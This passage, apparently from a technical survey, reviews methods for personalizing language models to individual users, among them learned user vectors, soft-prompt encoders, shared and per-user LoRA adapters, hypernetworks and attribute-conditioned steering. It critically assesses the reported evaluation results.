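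P-DPO had preference training and the model given the written preference did not, so the 70% result does not show that learned vectors express a preference better than words do. Because GPT-4 both labeled the training data and judged the outputs, the experiment shows that ten vectors can recover a rule that GPT-4 applies consistently, given thousands of examples of it. Participants in PRISM supplied far fewer examples, about 46 ratings each.

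### What 76 answers can show

The third test, PRISM, was the only one that used real people's preferences. Li and colleagues trained one Llama-3-8B model on it with P-DPO and another with ordinary DPO. Both models received each person's survey answers as text, so the ordinary DPO baseline was already partly personalized. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's self-description, stated preferences and other ratings, and prompted it to play that person and choose between the two models' answers.

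P-DPO won 64% of the comparisons when it used separate offsets, 62% with ten clusters and 66% with 100 clusters. Each percentage is based on 76 answers to 20 users, so the three versions won 49, 47 and 50 times, and these differences are too small to show which version is better. The margin of error for even the best result is about 11 percentage points, and it is larger if answers to the same user tend to succeed or fail together.

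Li and colleagues also counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. If 28% of comparisons were ties, each would score 64%. Ten of the 20 users were absent from training. The model had no offsets for them and could use only e₀ and their survey answers, so their part of the result does not depend on personal vectors.

Another run better isolates the effect of the vectors because it left out the survey text for P-DPO. With ten clusters, P-DPO won 51% of comparisons on the same 76 answers. On a larger sample of 256 answers to 70 users, it won 65%. The larger sample is better evidence, but the result still depends on GPT-4o's prediction of what each person would like.

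### A blind test with the people themselves

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues used the real users instead of the imitation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the PRISM ratings with the cluster version of P-DPO, using ten vectors per user. Each of the 530 returning participants talked to four models without knowing which was which: the original model, one trained by ordinary DPO on everyone's ratings, the P-DPO model with that person's vectors, and a model with a description of the person in its prompt.

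| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| P-DPO with personal vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Ordinary DPO on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Participants gave ratings from 0 to 100 after a conversation of several turns. Ordinary DPO achieved about three quarters of P-DPO's gain over the original model. The personal vectors added 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant difference. When participants ranked the four models after talking to them, the two trained models did not differ significantly in how often they came first.

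Training helped partly because it made answers longer. The two trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by 1.57. P-DPO still had a significant lead over the original model after adjusting for length. The prompted model did worse mostly because its answers were shorter, and Kirk and colleagues caution that prompting probably works better with stronger models than the ones they used.

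The small benefit of personal vectors may be partly due to PRISM. When people return to the same subjects, a model can give them suitable answers after learning only what most people asking about those subjects prefer. But this is the most direct evidence on P-DPO so far, and it suggests that a developer with a few dozen ratings per person should first train on everyone's ratings together and expect a modest further gain from personal vectors.

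The study also shows how far to trust the earlier verdicts from GPT-4o. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the same conversations. Across all participants, its results had a 0.99 correlation with the human ones, yet it ranked ordinary DPO above P-DPO. It identified a person's favorite among the four models 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 69% of the time. Such a judge can distinguish a good method from a poor one, but it can't establish whether one person's vectors help that person. Li and colleagues' judge also had some of the user's ratings in its prompt, which may have made it more accurate.

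### Computing the vectors from a history

The second design computes a soft prompt from a user's history instead of storing trained vectors for each user. *User Embedding Model for Personalized Language Prompting* (Doddapaneni, Sayana and colleagues, 2024) tests this design on film viewers. Its User Embedding Model takes the list of films a person has rated as input. For each film, an existing text encoder produces one vector for the title and genre, one for the rating and one for the description, and the system joins the three together. A three-layer Transformer then processes all the films at once, and a final layer converts the result into one soft-prompt vector per film. A history of 50 films becomes 50 vectors, whereas the same history written as text takes about 16,000 tokens.

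The task was to name the film genres each person likes and dislikes. Doddapaneni and colleagues trained the encoder together with the language model, FlanT5, on about 117,000 examples. With five films, the smaller version scored an F1 of 0.252, below the 0.273 of a model that received the five descriptions as text. The smaller version's score rose to 0.396 with 50 films and 0.404 with 100. The larger version reached 0.444 with 100 films.

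Doddapaneni and colleagues give the improvement over text prompts as 0.21 and 0.25 for the two sizes, but those figures match the gain over a much simpler baseline, which names the three most frequent genres in the history and scores 0.192. The gains over the text prompts in the same table are 0.13 and 0.18. Text also did much better when all of it fitted into the model. The smaller version of LongT5, a model built for long inputs, scored 0.529 with 50 films written out, but took four times as long to train. The encoder thus saves a lot of computation but loses much of the information in the history.

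*PERSOMA* (Hebert, Sayana and colleagues, 2024) recovered most of that loss with a stronger language model, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and a simpler encoder. Its best encoder converts each film to a vector independently of the others. It also works when the language model stays frozen.

| Method | 5 films | 10 films | 50 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Embedding Model, FlanT5 base | 0.252 | – | 0.396 |
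| PERSOMA, frozen PaLM 2 | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.541 |
| PERSOMA, PaLM 2 trained too | 0.278 | 0.316 | 0.569 |
| Text prompt, PaLM 2 trained | 0.285 | 0.335 | too long |

Training the encoder alone produced nearly all of the result here. Training the language model as well raised F1 by only 0.028 with 50 films and did not help with fewer. The lead over the User Embedding Model may not be due to the encoder, because the two systems also use different language models.

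On short histories, text was slightly better than soft prompts. The scores in the table use each person's most recent films, and the gap was wider when Hebert and colleagues picked the films at random. With ten random films, text scored 0.388 and PERSOMA 0.320. The encoder's advantage is that it can use a longer history, because 50 films take up 130 input positions instead of the 16,000 they need as text. Compressing the 50 films further, into 20 vectors, lowered the score to 0.371.

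Both papers test only whether a model can name genres. Naming genres doesn't require writing in a particular style, so the results are weak evidence of whether an encoder could convey to the model what Nora means by a plain summary.

### Prefixes from opinions

Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, start from survey answers instead of text. Their data comes from OpinionQA, in which 18,339 Americans answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 1,476. They convert each answer to a number between 0 and 1. For a question with the options "worry a lot," "worry a little" and "not worry at all," the numbers are 0, 0.5 and 1. They then give each person i a vector uᵢ and each question j a vector qⱼ, both with 16 numbers, and adjust them so that

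uᵢ · qⱼ ≈ the answer of person i to question j.

Collaborative filtering, a technique common in recommendation systems, gives each person a vector of 16 numbers. People who give similar answers get similar vectors, whatever their age or party. A small two-layer network then turns each person's vector into a prefix of learned vectors at every layer of a frozen language model. One network is trained on many people at once, so each person adds only 16 numbers.

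Across four language models, the prefixes correctly predicted 60% to 62% of people's answers, compared with 30% to 39% for prompts containing a person's demographic details or five of their other answers. Most of that gap probably comes from training on the survey, which the network had done and the baseline models had not, rather than from personalization. When Li, Peris and colleagues replaced each person's vector with the average for their political party, accuracy was still 53% to 56%, so a person's own vector added five to eight percentage points.

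### Making the prompt depend on the request

A fixed soft prompt gives the model the same vectors whether Nora wants a summary or a birthday message. Results from Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is a serious limit. In *Latent Personal Memory*, they compared several methods on multiple-choice questions about 20 users, each with a conversation history of about 32,000 tokens. They used Qwen3-8B as the language model and trained the modules to predict the text of the history. The model answered 31.2% of questions correctly with a fixed soft prompt of 450 vectors and 44.3% with a per-user LoRA. With their method it reached 48.2%, using about 65,000 numbers per user, far fewer than either of the other two.

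The method stores a small table of trained vectors, called memory slots, for each user. When a request arrives, a shared network compares it with the slots, gives more weight to the relevant ones, and combines them into a soft prompt. This worked better for preferences than for facts. Putting the whole history in the prompt scored higher overall than the memory slots did, at 53.3%. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about details of long conversations, the full history scored 71.1% and the memory slots 33.3%, no better than LoRA. To recall a detail such as which reservoir Nora wrote about in March, the system needs the text itself.

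An encoder can also use the current request. *CARD* (2026) describes Persona-Plug, which turns each past item into a vector and uses the current request to guide how it combines them into a single personal vector for a frozen model. Two other designs keep some of the user's text alongside the vectors. *CoPersona* (2026) uses a graph of related users to fill gaps in a person's history and adds retrieved items to the prompt. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) computes separate vectors for what a user wrote and for how it differs from what others wrote.

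That last design addresses a known weakness of soft embeddings computed from a few of a user's choices. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) found that such embeddings did surprisingly well on questions about personal interests but poorly on questions on which users disagree. An encoder can evidently capture a user's interest in gardening without capturing which side they take in an argument.

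*Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. Its soft prompt is the sum of a free vector table for the user and a set of vectors computed from the user's history, with more weight on items that are recent or resemble the request. A shared LoRA helps the language model use this prompt. The system needs 130 times fewer numbers per user than OPPU and did better on all six LaMP tasks tested.

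On movie tagging, with Llama-3.1-8B and the same test users as OPPU, accuracy was 59.5% without personalization and 75.1% with the full method, compared with 67.9% for the best version of OPPU. Removing the vectors computed from the history lowered accuracy to 73.3%, removing the shared LoRA lowered it to 70.2%, and removing the free user vectors lowered it to 65.7%. For these very active users, training stored information in the free vectors that the encoder did not extract from the same history.

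### Users outside the table

In the first design, training changes Nora's offset only when one of her own pairs comes up. A person absent from training therefore has no offset, and P-RLHF gives them e₀ alone. This is why its accuracy for new workers in the Reddit experiment was 55%, the same as ordinary DPO. A written self-description can help, because the language model processes it as text, but ratings a newcomer has already given elsewhere have no effect until the operator trains new vectors on them.

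Instead of such a table, an encoder learns a general rule for turning any history of the right kind into vectors. Hebert and colleagues split their data by person, so all of PERSOMA's scores are for people absent from training. However, the encoder has no input for a person who has rated no films.

Persona prefixes fall between the two designs. For a new person, Li, Peris and colleagues keep the question vectors and the network fixed and fit only the 16 personal numbers to that person's available answers. Depending on the language model, accuracy was 39% to 41% with one answer, 51% to 55% with 20, and 53% to 58% with 50. It took 50 answers for most of the models to do better than they had done for known people using only the average vector of each person's party.

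## Sharing parameters across users and generating adapters from a profile

In the original OPPU setup, a LoRA holds 4.19 million numbers, all fitted to one person's history. A persona prefix needs only 16 numbers per person, because a network trained on many people supplies the rest. Sui and colleagues ask how much of a user's adapter is specific to that user. If Nora's adapter mostly duplicates what is in other people's adapters, an operator can train the common part once and store only the remainder for her.

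### What users' adapters have in common

Sui and colleagues trained OPPU adapters for four LaMP tasks, with 49 to 101 users in each. For every user and every adapted matrix, they multiplied the two thin LoRA matrices to get the full update D, a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of numbers. The energy of the update is the sum of the squares of those numbers, so it measures how far training moved the matrix. If inputs pointed in every direction equally often, the energy would be proportional to the average squared change that D makes in the layer's output.

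They then looked for directions of change that recur across users. From one group of users, they computed the 32 output directions along which the group's updates act most strongly, after scaling the updates so that every user counted equally. If these directions are the columns of a matrix Q, the share of another user's update that they capture is

coverage = energy(QᵀD) / energy(D).

The 32 directions captured 54.1% to 67.9% of the update energy in users outside the group, depending on the task. Random directions captured 0.78%, which is 32 out of 4,096.

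Random directions are a very weak baseline, since adapters trained for the same task would overlap even if their users had nothing in common. Sui and colleagues therefore added a stricter control. They shuffled the real users' training examples among artificial users with histories of the same lengths, trained an adapter for each artificial user, and computed 32 directions from those adapters.

| Task | Energy captured by directions from real users | By directions from imitation users |
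|---|---|---|
| Movie tags | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| News categories | 62.1% | 41.1% |
| Paper titles | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Tweets | 62.0% | 46.2% |

Imitation users have no individual taste, yet these directions capture 66% to 79% as much as the real ones. Most of the shared structure therefore probably comes from the task, the training procedure or habits that nearly all these users have. The other 14 to 21 percentage points appear only when each person's data stays together, so they are better evidence that people differ along shared dimensions.

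Energy measures the size of a change in the weights, but a large change may have little effect on the answers. For movie tags and news categories, Sui and colleagues also measured how slightly strengthening each of eight shared directions would change the error on each request. They ranked the directions by this effect and compared the rankings between requests. In movie tagging, the rank correlation was 0.145 between two requests from the same person and 0.008 between requests from different people. In the news task, the correlations were 0.400 and 0.059, although some of the agreement between requests from the same person may come from journalists covering the same subjects repeatedly.

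The directions that help vary from person to person, but they vary more between one person's requests. After the researchers adjusted for overall sensitivity, differences between one person's requests accounted for 83% of the variation in movie tagging and 61% in the news task. A fixed adapter for Nora, like a fixed soft prompt, is therefore a compromise between her requests.

### Reusing other people's adapters

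The first methods for sharing parameters started from adapters that were already trained. Personalized Pieces (Per-Pcs), which some of OPPU's developers proposed in 2024, trains LoRAs for selected users and splits them into a pool of pieces. It then uses a new user's history to choose the pieces for that user's adapter. MTA (merge-then-adapt) keeps a bank of adapters based on selected "anchor" users. It merges the adapters most relevant to a new user, then trains an additional LoRA on that user's history.

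Per-Pcs and MTA both produce a sizable module for each user. In the versions that Sui and colleagues tested on product ratings, each user's module had 8.39 million parameters with Per-Pcs and 9.99 million with MTA, at least twice as many as the original OPPU adapter. With Per-Pcs, an operator could store less by keeping only the list of pieces and rebuilding the adapter when the user returns.

Borrowed adapters also helped much less on some tasks than on others. In movie tagging, accuracy was 47.0% without personalization, 50.3% with Per-Pcs, 52.6% with MTA, and 61.9% with OPPU. For paper titles, MTA matched OPPU, while Per-Pcs barely beat the unpersonalized model.

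### Adjusting one shared LoRA

Another approach trains a single LoRA on everyone's data and lets each user adjust it from the inside. In *PLUME*, Li and colleagues place a small square matrix cᵤ between the two shared LoRA matrices:

Wᵤ = W₀ + BcᵤA.

Here A and B have rank 64 and are the same for every user. A condenses the input into 64 numbers, cᵤ recombines them, and B turns the result into a change in the layer's output. If cᵤ leaves the 64 numbers unchanged, the user gets the ordinary shared LoRA. If one of these numbers happened to track formality, Nora's matrix could shrink it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, this design stores 4,096 numbers per user, compared with 524,288 for a private LoRA of the same rank.

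However, the change in the output always lies within the 64 directions that B provides. PLUME therefore adds a private rank-4 LoRA to each adapted matrix, for a total of 11.4 million numbers per user. A smaller version, PLUME-s, replaces these rank-4 LoRAs with one rank-8 LoRA shared across all of the user's layers and a rank-1 LoRA for each adapted matrix. Li and colleagues had found that the layers of a user's OPPU adapter often score above 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, so storing a full private LoRA for every layer seemed wasteful.

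The paper gives inconsistent sizes for PLUME-s. The ranks it reports imply 4,194,304 parameters per user, which matches its memory figure. This is 2.5% of the 167.8 million in the OPPU version the paper uses for comparison, but exactly the size of the adapters in the original OPPU test. PLUME-s may well make better use of that many parameters, since OPPU's writing scores fell when Li and colleagues lowered its rank, while PLUME-s came close to the large OPPU adapters or slightly beat them. It saves hardly any training time, taking 4 hours 42 minutes compared with 4 hours 53 minutes for OPPU.

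In *Aplaud*, Li and colleagues first rewrite the shared LoRA with a singular value decomposition, which expresses any matrix as a set of input directions, a set of output directions and a strength for each pair:

BA = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the strengths. A user's version is then

Wᵤ = W₀ + U(Σ + Cᵤ)Vᵀ + αᵤβᵤᵀ.

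The diagonal entries of Cᵤ make a pair stronger or weaker for that user, and the off-diagonal entries connect an input direction to a different output direction. The last term is a private LoRA of rank 1. The published formula also scales the shared term by a constant. Since U spans the same space as B, and V the same space as A, Cᵤ can produce exactly the same updates as PLUME's cᵤ, so the decomposition changes only where training starts and how it proceeds. Aplaud has about 3.5 million parameters per user, nearly three quarters of them in the rank-1 term.

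Both designs assume that the shared LoRA already contains most of the directions a user needs. Sui and colleagues' measurements cast doubt on this. Only 2.0% to 3.7% of the energy in users' OPPU updates lay in the output directions of the shared task LoRA, and the directions that users had in common were almost entirely different from the task LoRA's. The comparison isn't exact, because their task LoRA was much smaller than PLUME's. OPPU also doesn't restrict adapters to the task LoRA's directions, so an adapter that was restricted to them might still work well for a user.

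The ablations are consistent with this doubt. When Li and colleagues removed the parts of PLUME-s one at a time, the scores for abstracts and paper titles fell most without the rank-1 terms and least without the mixing matrix. *Aplaud* tests the mixing matrix alone and then adds the private term. The table shows the two surveys where the private term helped most.

| Version | Trust in science, Llama-2-7B | Family life, Mistral-7B |
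|---|---|---|
| Shared LoRA | 70.5% | 56.8% |
| Mixing matrix only | 75.0% | 57.5% |
| Mixing matrix and rank-1 term | 77.6% | 62.8% |
| Aplaud+, a compressed version | 79.7% | 65.4% |
| OPPU, rank 64 | 75.5% | 63.7% |

In the other ten comparisons, the private term changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.8 percentage points. Aplaud+ stores the mixing matrix as a product of two thinner matrices, so its lead can't come from having more parameters. The lead may come from its training procedure, which trains the mixing matrix, compresses it, trains it again and then fits the private term.

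Improving the shared LoRA can also help more than adding any personal component. Li and colleagues tested LoRA-One, which improves how a shared LoRA is trained without using any information about the user. With Llama-2-7B, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.408 on paper abstracts, above PLUME (0.396), OPPU (0.393) and every other personalized method. It did not beat all of them with Mistral-7B or on the other writing tasks, but a developer should still compare a personal module with the best shared adapter available, not just a standard one.

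Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, do away with training for each user. Their method, LatentPersonal, keeps only the diagonal of the mixing matrix:

Wᵤ = W₀ + B diag(zᵤ) A.

The vector zᵤ has one number for each rank of the shared LoRA. These numbers can strengthen, weaken or reverse the shared directions, but they can't mix them. An encoder computes zᵤ from a few of the user's past exchanges. To train it, Chen and colleagues split each person's data in two, so that the encoder reads one part and the adapted model has to predict the other. The encoder outputs a probability distribution for zᵤ, and the loss is

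loss = prediction error + β × KL(distribution for zᵤ, standard normal distribution).

KL divergence measures how far the first distribution is from the second. This penalty grows as zᵤ stores more information, so the encoder should keep only what helps to predict the user's other answers. If all of Nora's examples are about reservoirs, zᵤ should retain the examples' length but not their topic.

Chen and colleagues report especially good results with a single past exchange. They argue that a pretrained model already has the behavior each user wants and needs only a small push toward it. As evidence, they show that an unchanged model does better when its prompt includes a human-written description of the user's preference. This shows that the model can follow a preference once someone has identified it, but the encoder still has to identify it from one example.

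### LINEUP and its eight numbers

PerFit, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2026, leaves a model's weights alone and changes its representations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. It adds two low-rank shifts to them, a collective one and one for the individual user. In the news task, the personal shift took about 0.79 million numbers.

Sui and colleagues combine a shift of this kind with shared LoRAs in a method called LINEUP. It has a bank of 32 small LoRAs, called factors, each with rank 4 and covering the query and value matrices in every layer. Sui and colleagues train the whole bank together on many people's data, whereas each piece in Per-Pcs originally belonged to one user.

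**Recall.** The system averages the base model's input vectors over the text of each past item, then averages across items and compresses the result to 256 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into 32 scores, one for each factor. The system keeps the four highest-scoring factors in the classification and rating tasks and the top 16 in the writing tasks.

**Reweighting.** When a request x arrives, the system encodes it in the same way and adds a second set of scores:

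score of factor k = (score from the history) + λ × (score from the request).

The constant λ is 2 or 8, depending on the task. The four factors with the highest totals form the adapter for this request:

D = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + w₄F₄,

where each weight w is proportional to the exponential of the factor's score and the four weights add up to 1. Nora's history stays the same when she asks for a birthday message instead of a summary, but the weights change, and in the writing tasks the factors can change too.

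**Correction.** In one to three of the middle layers, the system then adjusts the representation h at selected positions in the text:

h′ = h + Vcᵤ.

V is a shared matrix with eight columns, and cᵤ is the user's code, a vector of eight numbers. A learned map computes an initial code from the user's history. Ten gradient steps on examples from the same history then refine the code, with a penalty for moving far from its initial value, while everything else stays fixed.

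LINEUP trains eight numbers for each user. For every request, it also needs the user's history, or at least the 32 scores computed from it. The eight numbers depend on shared components that contain about 75.6 million numbers.

Sui and colleagues tested whether a person's history contains a usable correction. They took up to 32 of each person's past items and computed the shift in representations that would reduce the error on them. They then removed the part shared by items with the same label and checked whether the rest pointed in a direction that would reduce error on new requests. On average it did when the history was the person's own, but other people's histories did not work reliably, even when those people used labels in similar proportions. Restricting the shift to eight shared dimensions in each layer kept only 35% of the benefit in movie tagging and 29% in the news task. Using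 a code of eight numbers therefore saves resources but may discard much of what the history could contribute.

LINEUP scored best on all six LaMP tasks in Sui and colleagues' tests. Their ablations indicate where the gain comes from.

| Version | Movie tags, accuracy | Paper titles, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 47.0% | 0.477 |
| Random set of factors for each user | 49.7% | 0.492 |
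| Factors chosen and weighted by history | 58.5% | 0.523 |
| Factors chosen and weighted by history and request | 63.4% | 0.549 |
| With the first version of the code | 63.9% | 0.555 |
| With the refined code | 64.5% | 0.564 |

In movie tagging, the personal code accounts for 1.1 of the 17.5 percentage points gained and the ten gradient steps for 0.6, so an operator could skip the gradient steps and lose little. Larger codes didn't reliably help either. Accuracy rose from 64.5% with eight numbers in the code to 65.3% with 32, but F1 stayed about the same and the scores for paper titles fell slightly. With two numbers, movie tagging was no better than with no code.

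Because the request contributes so much, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from personalization. A bank of 32 factors that responds to each request gives the model more capacity for the task, whoever is asking. The published ablations don't test how much this matters, which would require a version that chooses among all 32 factors based only on the request. The random sets show that a good choice of factors is important, but not whether that choice suits the person or the film.

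### Generating a whole adapter from a profile

LINEUP combines ready-made factors, whereas a hypernetwork can generate a new LoRA for each user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called Profile-to-PEFT (P2P). In the paper's tests, P2P scored higher on average than OPPU on classification and writing, with no training for the individual user.

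The base model first reads the user's history and summarizes how the user approaches the task. It is instructed to describe habits and tendencies without listing topics, so Nora's summary should mention her short sentences but not the topic of water. The system combines this summary with the two past items that best match the current request. A separate embedding model then turns the combined profile into a single vector e.

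The hypernetwork has to produce a different pair of LoRA matrices for each place in the base model. It therefore receives e together with two learned vectors, one for the type of matrix and one for the layer:

(A, B) for matrix type m in layer l = f(e, vector for m, vector for l).

The function f is a simple feed-forward network. The system evaluates it for all places in a single pass, producing a complete rank-8 LoRA in less than a second. Because the retrieved items depend on the request, the LoRA can change from one request to the next.

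Tan and colleagues don't train any personal adapters for the hypernetwork to copy. They generate a LoRA from what a person did up to some date, add it to the frozen base model, and measure the error on what the person did afterward. Gradients pass back through the base model into the hypernetwork, whose weights θ are what changes:

loss(θ) = average over users of [error on later items, with the LoRA generated from earlier ones].

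Testing on later items discourages the hypernetwork from memorizing a user's history. However, its only information about the user is the vector e. The LoRA it generates is as large as one trained directly, but two people whose profiles have nearly the same vector will get nearly the same LoRA.

Tan and colleagues changed the profile and tested the effect on users chosen because they differed from those in training. The table shows scores averaged over several tasks, with rating errors measured in stars.

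| Input to the hypernetwork | Classification accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and retrieved items | 58.1% | 0.326 | 0.258 |
| Summary only | 56.2% | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| Retrieved items only | 53.8% | 0.298 | 0.405 |
| "Random user profile" | 57.0% | 0.304 | 0.276 |
| "Shuffled user profile" | 53.5% | 0.307 | 0.322 |
| None: one shared LoRA | 53.6% | 0.295 | 0.410 |
| None: base model | 53.2% | 0.294 | 0.465 |

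The summary evidently contains most of the useful information. Without it, neither retrieved items nor the whole history, which gave 54.1% accuracy, did much better than one shared LoRA. An embedding model can apparently represent a description of someone's habits better than it can infer those habits from raw examples. The embedding model with eight billion parameters gave worse results than the one with four billion, most clearly on ratings.

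Tan and colleagues conclude from the results with shuffled profiles that the hypernetwork uses the content of a profile and has not merely learned its structure. The results with random profiles complicate this conclusion because they are close to those of the full method in classification and rating. The paper doesn't explain how a random profile differs from a shuffled one. If "random" means another person's profile, then over three quarters of the gain over the base model in classification, and about nine tenths of it in rating, doesn't depend on whose profile the system uses. The same would be true of only about a third of the gain in the writing tasks.

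One possible explanation is that P2P trains a single hypernetwork for all the tasks, and each profile reveals its task by describing how someone tags movies or rates products. The hypernetwork can therefore generate a good movie-tagging LoRA from any movie tagger's profile, while the shared LoRA in the comparison has to handle every task. Giving each user the profile of another person from the same task, and reporting results for each task, would separate the effect of adapting to the task from the effect of adapting to the user. Until someone does this, the writing results are better evidence of personalization in P2P than the classification results.

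### Users unlike the training population

The designs differ in what they require from a new user. The sizes in this table come from different base models and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Design | Trained numbers kept for each user | What a new user needs |
|---|---|---|
| MTA | 9.99 million | History and gradient steps |
| Per-Pcs | 8.39 million, if stored in full | History |
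| PLUME-s | 4.2 million | History and gradient steps |
| Aplaud | 3.5 million | History and gradient steps |
| PerFit | 0.79 million | History and gradient steps |
| LatentPersonal | One for each rank of the shared LoRA | A few past exchanges |
| LINEUP | 8 | History, and ten optional gradient steps |
| P2P | None | History or a written profile |

None of these methods personalizes the model for someone with neither a history nor a description. P2P comes closest, because a self-description can replace the summary. Tan and colleagues used ready-made profiles of people's backgrounds and personalities in two of their tests.

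Suppose Nora ends every summary with a question to the reader, and nobody in the training data did anything similar. MTA, PLUME, Aplaud and PerFit each train some parameters only for her, so they can learn the habit if her history is long enough, but they may also learn accidental patterns. Per-Pcs can use only pieces of other people's adapters, and LatentPersonal and LINEUP can only recombine directions that were useful to other people. P2P can use a description of the habit in her profile, but it must have learned from other users how to turn such a description into weights. When these methods fail, she will probably get an answer that suits people who resemble her in other ways, and the operator won't see a training error that indicates the failure.

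More varied training data should reduce this problem. Tan and colleagues grouped their training users into clusters with similar profiles and trained P2P on different numbers of clusters. Increasing the number from 10 to 50 raised classification F1 from about 0.51 to 0.56 for users unlike those in training. Training on all the users instead of 20% of them made almost no difference. Developers who want a hypernetwork to handle unusual users should therefore prioritize variety over number when collecting training users.

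Sui and colleagues also worked out when a user's own data is worth fitting at all. They analyzed a simplified model in which the error rises with the square of the distance from the user's best code. In any one direction, fitting improves on the code computed from the history exactly when

(q + 2ρ) × d² > σ² / n.

Here d² is the average squared distance between the starting code and the best one, q is how steeply the error rises, and ρ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the start. On the right, σ² is the noise in the user's examples and n is their number. For a typical user, the starting code is nearly right, so d is small and a handful of examples adds more noise than information. For an unusual user, d is large, so fitting helps with fewer examples. But fitting can only move the code within the eight directions that V provides, so it can't capture a habit outside them,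 however long the user's history is.

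## Steering one model with named attributes

With P2P and LINEUP, the model's weights still differ between users, although shared networks compute most of the difference. An operator can instead use the same trained components for everyone and describe each user by settings for named attributes. The developer chooses the attributes and trains a model to respond to them. The operator then obtains each user's settings, by asking or inferring them from the user's choices, and the system applies them to every request from that user. On a scale from 0 to 4, Nora's settings might be 1 for verbosity and 0 for complexity, while the engineer at the water company might have 3 for verbosity and 4 for complexity.

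### From control codes to attribute labels

The language model in *CTRL* (2019) always receives a control code before the text, both in training and in generation, so the probability of each token depends on the code as well as the earlier tokens. Given the code for reviews and a high rating, for example, it writes a favorable review. CTRL has about 50 codes, which don't cover every topic. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which introduced PPLM, compared the two systems and found matching CTRL codes for only five of its seven topics, with none for the military or space. PPLM leaves the language model's weights unchanged and uses a small classifier to push its activations toward the desired attribute as it writes, so a new attribute requires only a new classifier.

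In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to CTRL with many more codes. They derived its 844 codes from features that another network had found in text. Each code can be on, off or unspecified. A user describes what they want in one sentence, and a learned map converts the sentence into codes. For new concepts, the converted codes had a cosine similarity of 0.41 to settings fitted from labeled text, compared with 0.03 for simple matching of descriptions. A sentence is therefore a usable control, but the conversion is far from exact.

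*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied attribute labels to chat assistants. The developer trains an attribute prediction model on human ratings of answers, then uses it to label a larger collection of answers. The language model learns to write each answer given the prompt and the labels. When the model is in use, the operator sets the labels to the values a user wants. *HelpSteer* (2023) provides training data for this method, with answers rated from 0 to 4 on attributes including verbosity and complexity.

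Human and automatic evaluators preferred SteerLM's answers to those of many models trained with RLHF. That shows that the answers were good, but not that a verbosity of 1 produces a short text. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original training doesn't enforce this match. SteerLM 2.0 therefore trains the model toward the distribution that Bayes's rule gives for an answer y with attributes a:

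P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x).

The target distribution favors answers that the model would write anyway and that the attribute predictor would give the requested labels. To approximate this distribution, the developer samples several answers from the original SteerLM model and trains the new model on them.

Training on labels may also harm fluency. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a version of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity, a sign of unnatural text. This version was trained differently from the original SteerLM, so the result is only suggestive.

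### Stating the preference in words

A developer can avoid a fixed scale by training the model to follow written preferences. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) put these preferences in the system message, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. They had noticed that open models of the time responded poorly to unfamiliar system messages, and suspected this was because the models had been trained with one generic message.

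To build their training data, Lee and colleagues divided four broad dimensions (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness) into 18 narrower ones and wrote 107 sample values. For each of 66,000 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo then generated three new sets of values, turned each set into a system message and wrote an answer to suit it. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on the resulting 197,000 examples and called the model Janus.

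The test of Janus used 921 pairs of an instruction and a new system message. Human evaluators compared answers using a scoring guide for each item. Janus won or tied 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral's own instruction-trained model, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4, where a tie counted only if both answers were good. The evaluators judged how well an answer fit someone else's written values, so the test can't show whether a person with those values would have been satisfied.

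An ablation separates the effect of the system messages from that of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored each version from 1 to 5.

| System message in training | Answers in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 |
| None | Written for particular values | 4.01 |
| States those values | Written for particular values | 4.17 |

Nearly half of the gain came from the answers alone, without any stated preferences. Janus also scored only slightly lower when Lee and colleagues withheld the system message during the test. If a model can score almost as well without being given the user's values, the score must mostly reflect other qualities, such as thoroughness, and Janus did write longer answers than several of its rivals. Its three answers to the same instruction shared less wording than GPT-4 Turbo's (an average ROUGE-L of 0.23 against 0.28), which is better evidence that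 it used the system messages.

### Mixing specialized models

Instead of training one model to read settings, a developer can train a separate copy for each attribute and mix the copies in proportions that suit the user. There are two ways to do this. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average the weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two copies, each trained by reinforcement learning on a different reward, the user u gets

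θᵤ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the user's settings and add up to 1.

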